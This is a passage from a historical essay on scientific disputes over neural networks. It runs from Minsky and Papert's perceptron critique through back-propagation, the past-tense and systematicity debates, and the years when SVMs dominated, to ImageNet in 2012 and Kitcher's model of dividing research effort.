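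His admission of hostility deserves more trust than his claim of higher motives, because the admission went against his interest, while the claim helped his reputation when neural networks were back in fashion. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had told the New Yorker that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". He said the book's one fault was that it was "too good" and left nothing for students to do. The two men's motives matter more for their forecast about networks with many layers than for their proofs, because readers had to take the forecast largely on trust.

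### Did the book kill the field?

In a common version of the story, the critics held neural networks back for decades. *The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, names scientific rivalry as a key reason AI took nearly half a century to flourish after Rosenblatt. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, instead blames the misreading of their book. It says that nobody in 1969 knew an efficient way to train several layers, that it was wrong to conclude no such way exists, and that such confusions delayed the field by more than a decade.

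Two of the three main groups had left neural networks by about 1966, before the book came out, which doesn't fit the idea that it killed a healthy field. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with more than one adjustable layer and never succeeded. Meanwhile his own method, the Widrow–Hoff rule, was working well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, so he left neural networks for that work despite his considerable stake in them. When the book came out, he thought its results were good mathematics but largely irrelevant, because his group had already tried much more complicated networks.

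SRI's researchers gave a similar account. Rosen said their money was running out and each small improvement was harder to get than the last. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, had tried and failed to train more than one layer. The group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and spent eighteen months to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a robot. Rosen recalled that some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

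That recollection is a reason to hold the critics partly responsible. Minsky had argued publicly against perceptrons before publishing objections to them in 1961, and he consulted for SRI a couple of times. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the group's change of direction, and concludes that his and Papert's arguments had done much of their damage by the mid-1960s. But the group had just spent five years failing to solve the problem in question, so it was not obviously unfair to them that these arguments persuaded them.

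The shortage of computing power is harder to assess. Minos, the largest of the machines, had 6,600 adjustable weights, and SRI had no digital computer to simulate networks on until June 1964. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, doubted that more money would have helped, because the hardware to build a useful large network didn't exist. Papert rejected this kind of explanation, saying that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". One of them was a network that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 rounds of training. He concluded that the revival was largely a matter of cultural fashion. But if the computers of 1970 were good enough for those demonstrations, the main thing missing was a training method, and the revival had a technical cause. Larger and more practical networks would also have needed better computers.

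Rosenblatt never gave up. In his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak, named after a talking cat in a Saki story. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. ONR made only small grants, and ARPA wanted applications that he wasn't offering. Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget, which required military research to have a direct military use, and his Cornell colleague said the remaining money "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971, on his forty-third birthday. On the evidence available at the time, his persistence could look like paradigm loyalty, although he was right that networks with more layers were worth pursuing.

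Neural network research had already declined when the book appeared, and the book's larger effect was to keep it from recovering. Block complained in his review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure, and that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored. He was right, but he had no results from larger networks to offer, and few funders were looking for them. Readers took theorems about one trainable layer to apply to neural networks in general. A few researchers continued through the 1970s, mostly in work closer to brain science than to AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own approach. Olazaran traces that absence to the way the perceptron controversy ended, when the people most likely to develop a competing hypothesis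 had lost their funding or moved to other work.

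## Symbolic critics against connectionists, 1985–2001

In 1976 Newell and Simon had found no hypothesis that competed with theirs. One appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), in which the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues presented neural network models of perception, memory and language. They also described back-propagation, a way to train networks with many layers, which Minsky and Papert had expected to be sterile. By 1988 linguists and philosophers had written long rebuttals of the new connectionism, and Minsky and Papert had reissued their book with new objections.

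### How back-propagation works

Training a network with several layers is hard because it is difficult to tell which weights caused an error. The trainer knows what an output unit should have done, but not what the hidden units, those between input and output, should have done. Rosenblatt had suggested in 1962 that errors could be passed backwards through the network. He used the term "back-propagating", but according to Olazaran he had no quantitative theory of how such a network would perform. Paul Werbos developed a technique equivalent to modern back-propagation in the 1970s and tried without success to get people to use it in neural networks. The version that became popular came from Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986.

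Each of their units outputs 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the unit's weighted inputs. The output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as s increases, so a small change in a weight changes the output slightly, and the trainer can calculate whether the change helps. With Rosenblatt's on-off units, a small change usually has no effect. Widrow later wrote that the idea never occurred to researchers in the 1960s largely because they worked almost entirely with on-off units.

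One round of training has four steps:

1. The network receives an example, and each layer passes its outputs forward to the next.
2. Each output unit, with output o and target t, gets an error signal δ = o(1 − o)(t − o).
3. Each hidden unit, with output h, gets an error signal δ = h(1 − h) × (the sum, over the units it feeds, of their error signals times the connecting weights).
4. Every weight changes by ηδx, where η is a small positive number, δ belongs to the unit at the receiving end and x is the signal the connection carried.

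Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when it should give 1. Its error signal is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds it through a weight of −2, so the hidden unit has been holding the output down. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.096 × (−2), or −0.048. With η at 0.5, the weight on an input of 1 to that hidden unit falls by 0.024. Next time the hidden unit will be slightly less active and hold the output down less. In a deeper network, the backward pass repeats step 3 layer by layer, and it takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

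Repeating this over many examples gradually reduces the total error. The method can get stuck at a local minimum, where any small change would increase the error even though a lower error is possible elsewhere. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams admitted that they couldn't rule this out, but reported that in their simulations the method led to solutions "in virtually every case". They claimed to have answered Minsky and Papert's challenge.

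Stephen Grossberg, another neural network researcher, objected that back-propagation's backward pass uses copies of the forward weights, which a brain has no plausible way to transport. He had a rival system, which others criticised on similar grounds. Rumelhart and his colleagues had not claimed to model brain activity, so Grossberg's objection did not count against back-propagation as an engineering method.

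### The English past tense

The model that most angered linguists was a network Rumelhart and McClelland had built to convert the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. It had a single layer of trainable weights and used Rosenblatt's learning rule rather than back-propagation. Most English verbs add "-ed", but some, such as "sing" and "go", do not. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again. Linguists generally thought that a child who said "comed" had discovered a rule and was applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network could make the same mistake without containing any explicit rule.

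Their network had a fixed set of inputs, so to encode words of different lengths, they represented each word by the three-sound sequences it contains. With # for the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#. They broke these sequences down into features such as whether a sound is a vowel. They used 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular. Training began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and after ten rounds they added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then began to produce forms like "comed" for verbs it had previously got right.

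Steven Pinker, a psychologist at MIT, and the linguist Alan Prince published a detailed rebuttal in 1988. Both worked in the tradition of generative linguistics, which explains language by rules and structured representations. A network that worked without either threatened the theory they had built their careers on. Pinker later wrote *Words and Rules* (1999), about the alternative they defended, in which a rule produces regular forms and memory supplies irregular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland had a comparable stake, since the model was one of their best-known demonstrations that rules were unnecessary.

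Pinker and Prince's objections were specific enough to check. They estimated that the network ranked the right past tense first for only about 67% of verb stems. It also made errors that children rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged". Its childlike sequence of errors depended on the sudden change in the training verbs, whereas surveys of speech to children found a steady proportion of regular and irregular verbs.

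They also showed that the encoding was faulty. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same three-sound sequences, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no sequences in common, so the network treated them as unrelated, although neighbouring sounds often swap places in languages, as when "brid" became "bird". The network could also learn to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as it could learn patterns that occur in human languages.

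Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the test with an encoder-decoder, a type of network designed for machine translation. One part processes the verb's sounds in order and another produces the past tense one sound at a time, so the three-sound sequences are unnecessary. They gave it no information about phonology and used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, keeping a tenth for the final test. For comparison, they trained a rule-based learner of the kind Pinker and Prince favoured, which starts with a list of phonological features.

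| Correct past tenses | Rule-based learner | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regular verbs not seen in training | 100% | 98.9% |
| Irregular verbs seen in training | 0% | 97.6% |
| Irregular verbs not seen in training | 0% | 28.6% |
| All verbs not seen in training | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The network's errors on new irregular verbs were mostly the kind people make, such as "throwed". It produced no blends like "ated", though it did turn "try" into "traud". During training, it switched back and forth between correct and over-regular forms of individual verbs, as some children do, even though the set of training verbs never changed. Kirov and Cotterell acknowledged that it showed no clear general dip of the "came, comed, came" kind and that it might still learn patterns no human language has. They also wrote that Rumelhart and McClelland had held no verbs back for testing, but the 1986 chapter reports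 testing its network on 86 rarer verbs left out of training.

A network can produce correct past tenses without treating verbs as people do, so Kirov and Cotterell tested models on 74 invented verbs, such as "rife", for which 24 volunteers had earlier supplied past tenses. They measured how well each model's preferences matched the volunteers' choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, while the rule-based learner scored 0.35 and 0.36.

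Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) re-examined this advantage in *Are we there yet?* and found that it did not hold. They trained the same kind of network several times, and its agreement with people varied from one run to the next. Training starts from random weights, so two runs can learn the known verbs equally well and still differ on invented ones. When they treated each run as one volunteer and combined the results, the network fitted the human data worse than an older rule-based model. Other training methods and measures led to the same conclusion.

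Pinker and Prince were therefore right about the 1986 model. They were wrong, at least about learning the past tense, to suggest that its failings would extend to neural networks in general. They cared most about whether people form the past tense the way a network does. That question is still open, and a network's accuracy alone can't settle it.

Prince's later career shows the risk of inferring too much from a researcher's camp. In the early 1990s he and Paul Smolensky, a member of the *Parallel Distributed Processing* group, developed optimality theory, which treats the sound pattern of a language as the best compromise between competing constraints. The theory drew partly on Smolensky's earlier work on neural networks and became one of the most influential in generative phonology.

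### Systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988), which appeared in the same issue of the journal *Cognition* as Pinker and Prince's rebuttal. It concerns systematicity, the property that whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". The argument runs roughly as follows:

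1. Human thought is systematic.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why this is so, and showing that it is possible is not enough.
3. Symbolic theories explain it. If a thought is built out of symbols for John, Mary and loving, then anyone with the parts and the rules for combining them can build both thoughts.
4. Connectionist theories do not. A network could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and no unit for "Mary loves John", and nothing in connectionism rules this out.

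A connectionist could reply that a network can represent John, Mary and loving separately and combine them. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network would implement a symbolic system, so psychologists could leave it to neuroscientists, much as a programmer can ignore a computer's transistors. On their argument, a network either fails to explain systematicity or explains it only by implementing a symbolic system.

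Fodor had argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language of symbols, and Pylyshyn had defended a similar view in his own book. If networks could think without such a language, both would have been wrong about their central claim. But they published their argument against connectionism in full, and whether its premises are true does not depend on who proposed them.

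Smolensky tried to escape between the two alternatives. He represented a sentence by multiplying a list of numbers for each word with a list for the role it plays, then adding up the results. For example, let John be (1, 1) and Mary be (1, −1), let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved be (0.8, −0.6), and ignore the verb. Multiplying each number for a word by each number for its role gives four products. For "John loves Mary" the totals are

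(1.4, 0.2; −0.2, 1.4)

and for "Mary loves John" they are (1.4, 0.2; 0.2, −1.4). No single number stands for John. But to find the lover in the first sentence, the network multiplies each pair by (0.6, 0.8) and adds. This gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, which is John. The same operation on the other sentence gives (1, −1), which is Mary.

Smolensky argued that this gives a network structured representations without making it a classical symbol system, because John is not physically present as a separate part. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this is why the proposal fails. In their view, a part that is not really there cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain why the two thoughts go together. They also complained that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, not that it must be. That complaint may apply to symbol systems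 too. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has pointed out that a symbol system can lack systematicity if, for example, its grammar allows "John" only as a subject. Symbolic theorists have to assume that the grammar has no such gaps, and it is not obvious why connectionists may not add an assumption of their own.

Gary Marcus tested the argument with an experiment. He came to the dispute from the symbolic side, having studied children's past-tense errors with Pinker as a doctoral student. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a network trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. People who see 1010 copied as 1010 and 0100 as 0100 will readily copy 1111, but the network tended to answer 1110.

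Step 4 of back-propagation explains why. A weight changes in proportion to the signal it carries, and the last input was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The last output unit learned to stay off. Marcus was right that networks of this design cannot be relied on to extend a rule to inputs unlike their training examples. A network that uses the same weights for every position avoids this failure, because what it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus did not want to abandon neural networks, but he argued that they need a way to represent variables, such as the x in "the copy of x is x". He later made many public forecasts about deep learning on similar grounds.

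Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested newer networks in 2018 with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump twice", for instance, becomes JUMP JUMP. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, their best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. But when the training examples included "jump" only on its own, and other verbs in many combinations, no network correctly translated more than about 1% of the longer commands containing "jump". When the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best result was about 21%. These results were strong evidence that success on random test examples does not demonstrate systematicity.

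The failure was weaker evidence about what networks could ever do. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, on a long series of small tasks. Each task gave the words new meanings, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work out how to combine the examples it was shown. After training, it did about as well as 25 human volunteers, who got roughly 80% right on a similar task with invented words, and it made some of the same mistakes. It also handled the "jump" test almost perfectly, but not the test with longer outputs. Lake and Baroni, who had done more than most to publicise the failure, had found a training method that largely removed it without adding symbolic machinery.

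LLMs achieved similar results with a different method. Denny Zhou and colleagues reported in 2022 that an OpenAI model solved at least 99% of SCAN, including the longer commands, when given 14 worked examples of how to break a command into parts and solve them in order. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it solved only 16%. The researchers had thus supplied much of the systematic procedure themselves. SCAN might also have been in the model's training data, since it had been on the internet for years.

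An LLM of 2025 or 2026 can easily exchange John and Mary in a sentence it has been given, but LLMs have had trouble reversing facts they learned in training. In a 2023 study of this "reversal curse", Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is a problem with retrieving facts and does not show that the model could not represent one of the two sentences.

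The answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma now depends on what happens inside the models. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues investigated this using patterns such as ABA and ABB, which Marcus had used to test rule learning in seven-month-old infants. They found components in early layers that convert words into something like abstract variables, others in middle layers that continue their pattern, and others in later layers that turn the result back into a word.

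Symbolic theorists can reasonably see this as support for the claim that abstract reasoning requires variables. But the model acquired these variables by learning to predict text, which many critics had doubted a network could do. It is also unclear whether the model merely implements a symbol system. Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A program that applied the cipher's rule would be equally accurate on both. But the plausibility of a conclusion also affects how people reason, so this sensitivity may make LLMs less like classical symbol systems without making them less like us.

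Fodor and Pylyshyn had identified a real gap in the networks of 1988, most of which had no general way to combine parts. Their argument was not strictly a forecast that networks would fail, and it included no date. Readers who took it as proof that networks could never generalise systematically overlooked the second half of the dilemma, which allowed that a network could do so by implementing a symbolic system.

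### The second edition of *Perceptrons*

Minsky and Papert made a forecast about size. Liu writes in *reading perceptron book* that their 1988 edition kept the text of a 1972 printing and added a prologue and an epilogue, because they felt people had missed the book's lesson and history was repeating itself. By then their reputations were tied to what they had written about networks in 1969. Papert had become less attached to symbolic AI than this might suggest. His article of the same year criticised Newell as well as the connectionists for believing that a single mechanism could explain the whole mind. He compared this to explaining a tiger's stripes by the origin of life.

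Minsky and Papert's main evidence was how slowly small networks learned. One network took 2,232 training cycles to learn exclusive-or, with 558 presentations of each of the four possible inputs. Papert asked whether to be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned "so slowly and laboriously". Another network needed 2,825 presentations of each of 16 patterns, or 45,200 in total, to learn parity for four inputs. Minsky and Papert wrote that they could not tell whether this was a good or bad result without knowing why it took so many presentations.

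Going from two inputs to four multiplied the number of training presentations by about twenty. If every further pair of inputs did the same, a network with 20 inputs would need over a quadrillion presentations. This calculation illustrates Minsky and Papert's worry, though they did not make it themselves. Two small experiments cannot establish a law, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had no theory that ruled out such growth.

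Papert had another reason for pessimism. He described exclusive-or as two tasks learned in one network, "yes" to 1 and 0 and "yes" to 0 and 1, each of which is much easier to learn alone. A theorem in the 1969 book shows that the added difficulty of combining tasks can be arbitrarily large for perceptrons. A simple perceptron can tell whether region A of a picture has more active points than region C, and another can tell whether B has more than C. But to tell whether both are true, a perceptron needs units connected to more and more points as the picture grows. Papert thought connectionists should assume their new networks might have the same problem until they showed otherwise.

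Minsky and Papert therefore predicted that back-propagation, as a form of hill-climbing, would always work on easy problems but almost always become impractical on large and complex ones. They said that the situation seemed "not to have changed much" since the early years of cybernetics. Papert said more bluntly that the new theories might be "built on quicksand" and that networks, like brute-force search, "scale very badly".

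The first evidence against this was already available. In 1986 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with each layer fully connected to the next. This gave it about 18,000 weights, compared with 20 or so in the parity network. After 50,000 training cycles, which took about 12 hours on a computer of the time, it was 95% accurate on its 1,024 training words and 78% accurate on new text. DECtalk, a commercial rule-based system, was still better but had taken years to develop. NETtalk was nearly a thousand times the size of the parity network, yet it learned a useful task in roughly the same number of cycles. In 1989 Gerald Tesauro's backgammon network beat seven other programs at a computer olympiad.

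Later networks settled the matter for most practical purposes. GPT-3, also trained by back-propagation, has about ten million times as many parameters as NETtalk, and its loss still followed the scaling curve.

Part of the explanation is that local minima are less of a problem in large networks than one might expect. At a local minimum the error has to rise in every direction. If it were equally likely to curve up or down in each of n directions, the chance of it curving up in all of them would be 1 in 2^n, which is negligible for thousands of weights. Real networks aren't random in this way, but Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that most of the places where training seems to stall are saddle points, from which there is still a way down. The task also matters. In parity, changing any one input reverses the answer, so a network that has learned part of the pattern does no better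 than one that guesses. Speech, pictures and text have regularities that a network can learn separately, and learning each one reduces the error.

Minsky and Papert were right about parity. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that when the answer depends on the parity of an unknown set of inputs, the slope that back-propagation follows contains almost no information about which set it is, and less as the number of inputs grows. Minsky and Papert were also right that "virtually nothing" had been proved about when back-propagation works, and that the claim of success in virtually every case went well beyond the evidence. They were wrong to expect the problems people cared about to behave like the ones they could analyse.

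Minsky gave Olazaran another reason why the prediction failed. He said that learning "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, but that nobody now minded a million. Cheaper computing had made longer training practical, though the theorems still held. He still doubted that the new networks had solved a difficult problem, but he conceded, against his own side's interest, that symbolic AI would have a good deal of trouble without some "fuzzyness".

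Minsky never accepted that back-propagation had answered *Perceptrons* (1969), his book with Papert. In a 2011 interview, *The problem with perceptrons*, he said that a "false rumor" had convinced neural network researchers that a slightly different way of training overcame the limits he and Papert had proved. He maintained that a network without internal loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture. But the book's theorems do not cover a network whose hidden units can be trained and connected to every input.

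Such a network can compute parity for n inputs with n hidden units. The first hidden unit fires if at least one input is active, the next if at least two are, and so on. Their weights to the output alternate between 1 and −1. With three active inputs the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's network had learned essentially this solution for four inputs. Minsky had a point if he meant that one fixed network of this kind can't handle pictures of unlimited size, but researchers had good grounds for saying that hidden layers had removed the old restriction.

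## Neural network researchers as a losing minority, 1988–2012

The connectionist revival of the 1980s was short. Hand-written rules lost ground over the next twenty years, as connectionists had hoped, but mostly to statistical methods that owed little to neural networks. By 2000 most machine learning researchers had given up on networks with many layers, and the few who hadn't were struggling to publish.

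### Statistical methods replace hand-written rules

Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech recognition group from 1972, had his programs estimate probabilities from recordings and text instead of applying rules written by phoneticians and grammarians. In the late 1980s members of the group did the same for translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Given a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

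P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability of e as a piece of English, which the program estimated by counting short sequences of words. P(f | e) is the probability that e would be translated into French as f, which the program estimated from pairs of translated sentences. Suppose "the house blue" and "the blue house" match "la maison bleue" equally well word for word, but the second is a thousand times more likely as English. The program then ranks the second higher, even though it has no rule about where English adjectives go.

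People whose expertise was in writing such rules stood to lose from this. In 1988 a reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, told the group that the field had known statistical translation to be a mistake since 1950, and that the crude force of computers was not science. Jelinek is remembered for remarking that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. But he had attended Chomsky's lectures as a student and considered becoming a linguist, so hostility alone does not explain his methods. By the mid-2000s statistical programs were beating rule-based ones in most public comparisons, which made the reviewer's confidence look misplaced.

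### The case against neural networks

In machine learning, the main rival to neural networks was the support vector machine (SVM), which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs introduced in 1992. Yann LeCun, who had built a network there that read handwritten postcodes, worked in the same department. To separate two classes of examples, an SVM looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. If each example x has a label t of 1 or −1, training means finding the weights w and the constant b that

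minimise |w|² subject to t(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example

A kernel, which measures how similar two examples are, lets the same procedure draw curved boundaries. The problem is convex (roughly, its error surface is bowl-shaped), so training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum.

The error surface of a neural network with hidden layers is not convex. For example, a network can compute exclusive-or with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the output and therefore the error unchanged. If the surface were convex, the weights halfway between the two versions would give an error at least as low. But at that point the hidden units are identical and act as a single unit, so the network cannot compute exclusive-or.

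A French researcher interviewed for *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) recalled that SVM supporters made this objection to every paper his group submitted. The objection was correct, but it mattered less than they claimed. A guarantee of finding the best model in a limited class doesn't help if every model in that class is poor. The standard algorithm for training IBM's speech models could also get stuck at a local optimum, yet speech researchers had used it for decades.

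Vanishing gradients were a more practical problem. Back-propagation multiplies the error signal by h(1 − h) at every hidden layer, and since a unit's output h lies between 0 and 1, this factor is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this in a 1991 thesis supervised by Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994. All of them worked on neural networks, so their findings went against their own interests and deserved to be taken seriously.

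Neural networks also needed more data than most researchers had. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) points out that the best type of model can depend on the amount of data, and that SVMs often do better on small datasets. LeCun's early work on postcodes used 9,298 images of digits. In 2000, a researcher with a dataset of that size had good reason to choose an SVM.

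In March 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, the head of the department at Bell Labs, made two bets, each for a dinner, that were easier to score than most forecasts on either side of this dispute. Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would be able to explain quantitatively why large networks trained on large datasets work as well as they do. Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995. Both men bet in favour of the approach they had worked on, and both lost.

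### How the minority held on

Cardon and colleagues place the worst years between 1995 and 2007. A computer vision researcher told them that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train deep networks, and that when LeCun visited the researcher's laboratory, nobody there wanted to have lunch with him. When LeCun said his ten-layer network did as well as an SVM, people in the laboratory asked what was new about that, and he answered that there wasn't enough data yet.

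That answer resembles the kind of excuse Lakatos thought typical of a degenerating programme, and Dotan and Milli describe blaming a shortage of data or computing power as a standard way to protect a favoured type of model. But the answer also implied a prediction that networks would pull ahead once datasets grew. LeCun gave a reason to expect this in a 2009 talk, *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features*. He noted that an SVM depends on people to design a good representation of its input, and argued that the next step was for machines to learn the representation themselves.

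The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported the group around LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton through a small programme, which Hinton led from 2004, that let them meet and exchange ideas. *Neurons Spike Back* calls CIFAR the only institution that supported the group, but DARPA was also paying for LeCun's work on robots that learned to recognise where they could drive. Schmidhuber worked separately in Switzerland. In 1997 he and Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a network whose memory cells pass their contents from one step to the next multiplied by 1, so that the error signal does not have to shrink as it travels back through the steps.

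In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to train a deep network by first teaching each layer in turn the patterns in its input, mostly without labels, and then adjusting the whole network. The paper drew new attention to the field. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber later complained that he had done much the same with recurrent networks in the early 1990s and that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had failed to make this clear.

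After NIPS, the field's leading conference, turned down the group's papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove the participants there. LeCun told them that machine learning had an epidemic of "convexitis". He argued that if networks worked and theory could not explain why, the theory was at fault. A decade later Ali Rahimi, who had worked on kernel methods, compared deep learning to alchemy because it still lacked a theory of why it worked. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers have almost always built things before anyone understood them.

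Some of the rejections look like prejudice. Early in 2012 LeCun wrote to an organiser of CVPR, the main computer vision conference, to withdraw a paper on labelling every pixel in a photograph. He said that it beat all published results on three standard datasets and was much faster than its competitors, but that the reviewers had held it against the paper that its features were learned rather than designed by hand. He announced that he would stop submitting to vision conferences. The paper was almost certainly *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012), because he mentions "purity tree" and "optimal cover" in the letter. Another leading conference, ICML, published it that June. However, this account of the reviews comes from LeCun, who as a rejected author was poorly placed to judge the reviewers.

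Cardon and colleagues found that work on neural networks overtook symbolic AI in citations in the mid-1990s, although their interviewees remember being outcasts at the time. Vayre (2022), in *Artificial intelligence*, warns that quantitative history can sort events into categories that are too general. That seems to have happened here, because the search included any paper that mentioned artificial neural networks, whatever its field, and because the people rejecting LeCun's papers mostly favored other ways of learning from data, not symbolic AI.

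### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues paid thousands of online workers to label. An annual contest based on it began in 2010, in which programs learned to recognize 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million of the photographs. A program could make five guesses for each new photograph, and it made an error if none was right. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%.

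Hinton entered in 2012 with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their network had 60 million weights, about 50 for every training photograph, and took a week to train on two graphics processors. The leading rivals measured edges and colours with formulas that researchers had refined over many years, then trained simpler classifiers, often SVMs, on the results. ImageNet published these error rates:

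| Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Hinton's team, with extra training data | 15.3% |
| Hinton's team, with the supplied data only | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |

The next three teams were within one percentage point of each other, while the network was almost ten points ahead of all of them.

Krizhevsky presented the result in October at a conference in Florence. According to the vision researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues, the leading figures in the field protested that such a method could not work, and felt that ten years of careful refinement had been wasted. Someone asked whether the network could cope if an object moved within the image. Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, so LeCun answered it from the back of the room. Li asked LeCun whether these networks really differed from the ones he had invented in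 the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. The story is probably exaggerated, since the interviewee was speaking more than five years later and got several of the figures wrong. All three interviewees had also taken part in the revival of neural networks, so the interviews don't include the other side's account.

The protesters reasonably asked whether success at naming the main object in a photograph would carry over to other tasks. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, who had doubted neural networks, helped answer the question. In 2013 he and three colleagues used a network first trained on ImageNet to find and outline objects on PASCAL, an older and smaller test, and beat the previous best score by more than 30%. Networks had also taken over the ImageNet contest by 2014, when the winning error rate was 6.7%. A year later it was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer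 Vision* (2026) gives for a trained person. Most of the vision researchers changed their methods within about two years, so Planck's remark about opponents dying off does not describe this episode.

Dotan and Milli object that the contest also changed what counted as success, because it rewarded models that do well with abundant data and computing power. This is true, and an SVM can still be the better choice for a few hundred examples. But vision researchers had designed the contest for their own purposes, and hand-designed features had won it in both previous years. The 2012 result was also less sudden than it looked from within computer vision. In *Deep Learning 2012*, written at the time, a machine learning blogger listed the wide adoption of deep networks in speech recognition among the year's successes, and he had already noticed a comeback at ICML in 2011.

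Much of what changed between 1995 and 2012 was not part of the original dispute. Graphics processors could train a network up to 70 times faster, and ImageNet supplied the data. Krizhevsky's network also used hidden units that pass on any positive total unchanged, which replaced the factor h(1 − h) with 1, so the error signal shrank much less. None of this made the problem convex, but it turned out that a network could perform very well without finding the best solution.

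### Why a community gains from stubborn members

Judging by the evidence available in 2000, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber were showing paradigm loyalty to neural networks, and they had a great deal at stake. But anyone who had discounted their forecasts for these reasons would have been more wrong in 2012 than someone who had believed them.

It helps to separate what a researcher should believe from what a researcher should work on. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this distinction precise in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). Suppose that ten laboratories are trying to solve a problem, that method A is more promising than method B, and that each extra laboratory adds less than the one before. The numbers here are invented, and the two methods succeed or fail independently:

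| Labs on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 60% | 0% | 60.0% |
| 9 and 1 | 59% | 10% | 63.1% |
| 8 and 2 | 58% | 15% | 64.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 56% | 18% | 63.9% |

The community is most likely to solve the problem if eight of the ten laboratories use the better method and two use B, even though everyone agrees that B will probably fail.

Kitcher also showed that selfish motives can produce a good division of laboratories between methods without a planner. If every laboratory wants the credit, and those using a successful method are equally likely to get it, some will gain by switching to the less popular method. With nine laboratories on A and one on B, a laboratory on A has a 6.6% chance of the credit (59% divided by nine) and would have a 7.5% chance if it moved to B. Once two are on B, no laboratory gains by moving.

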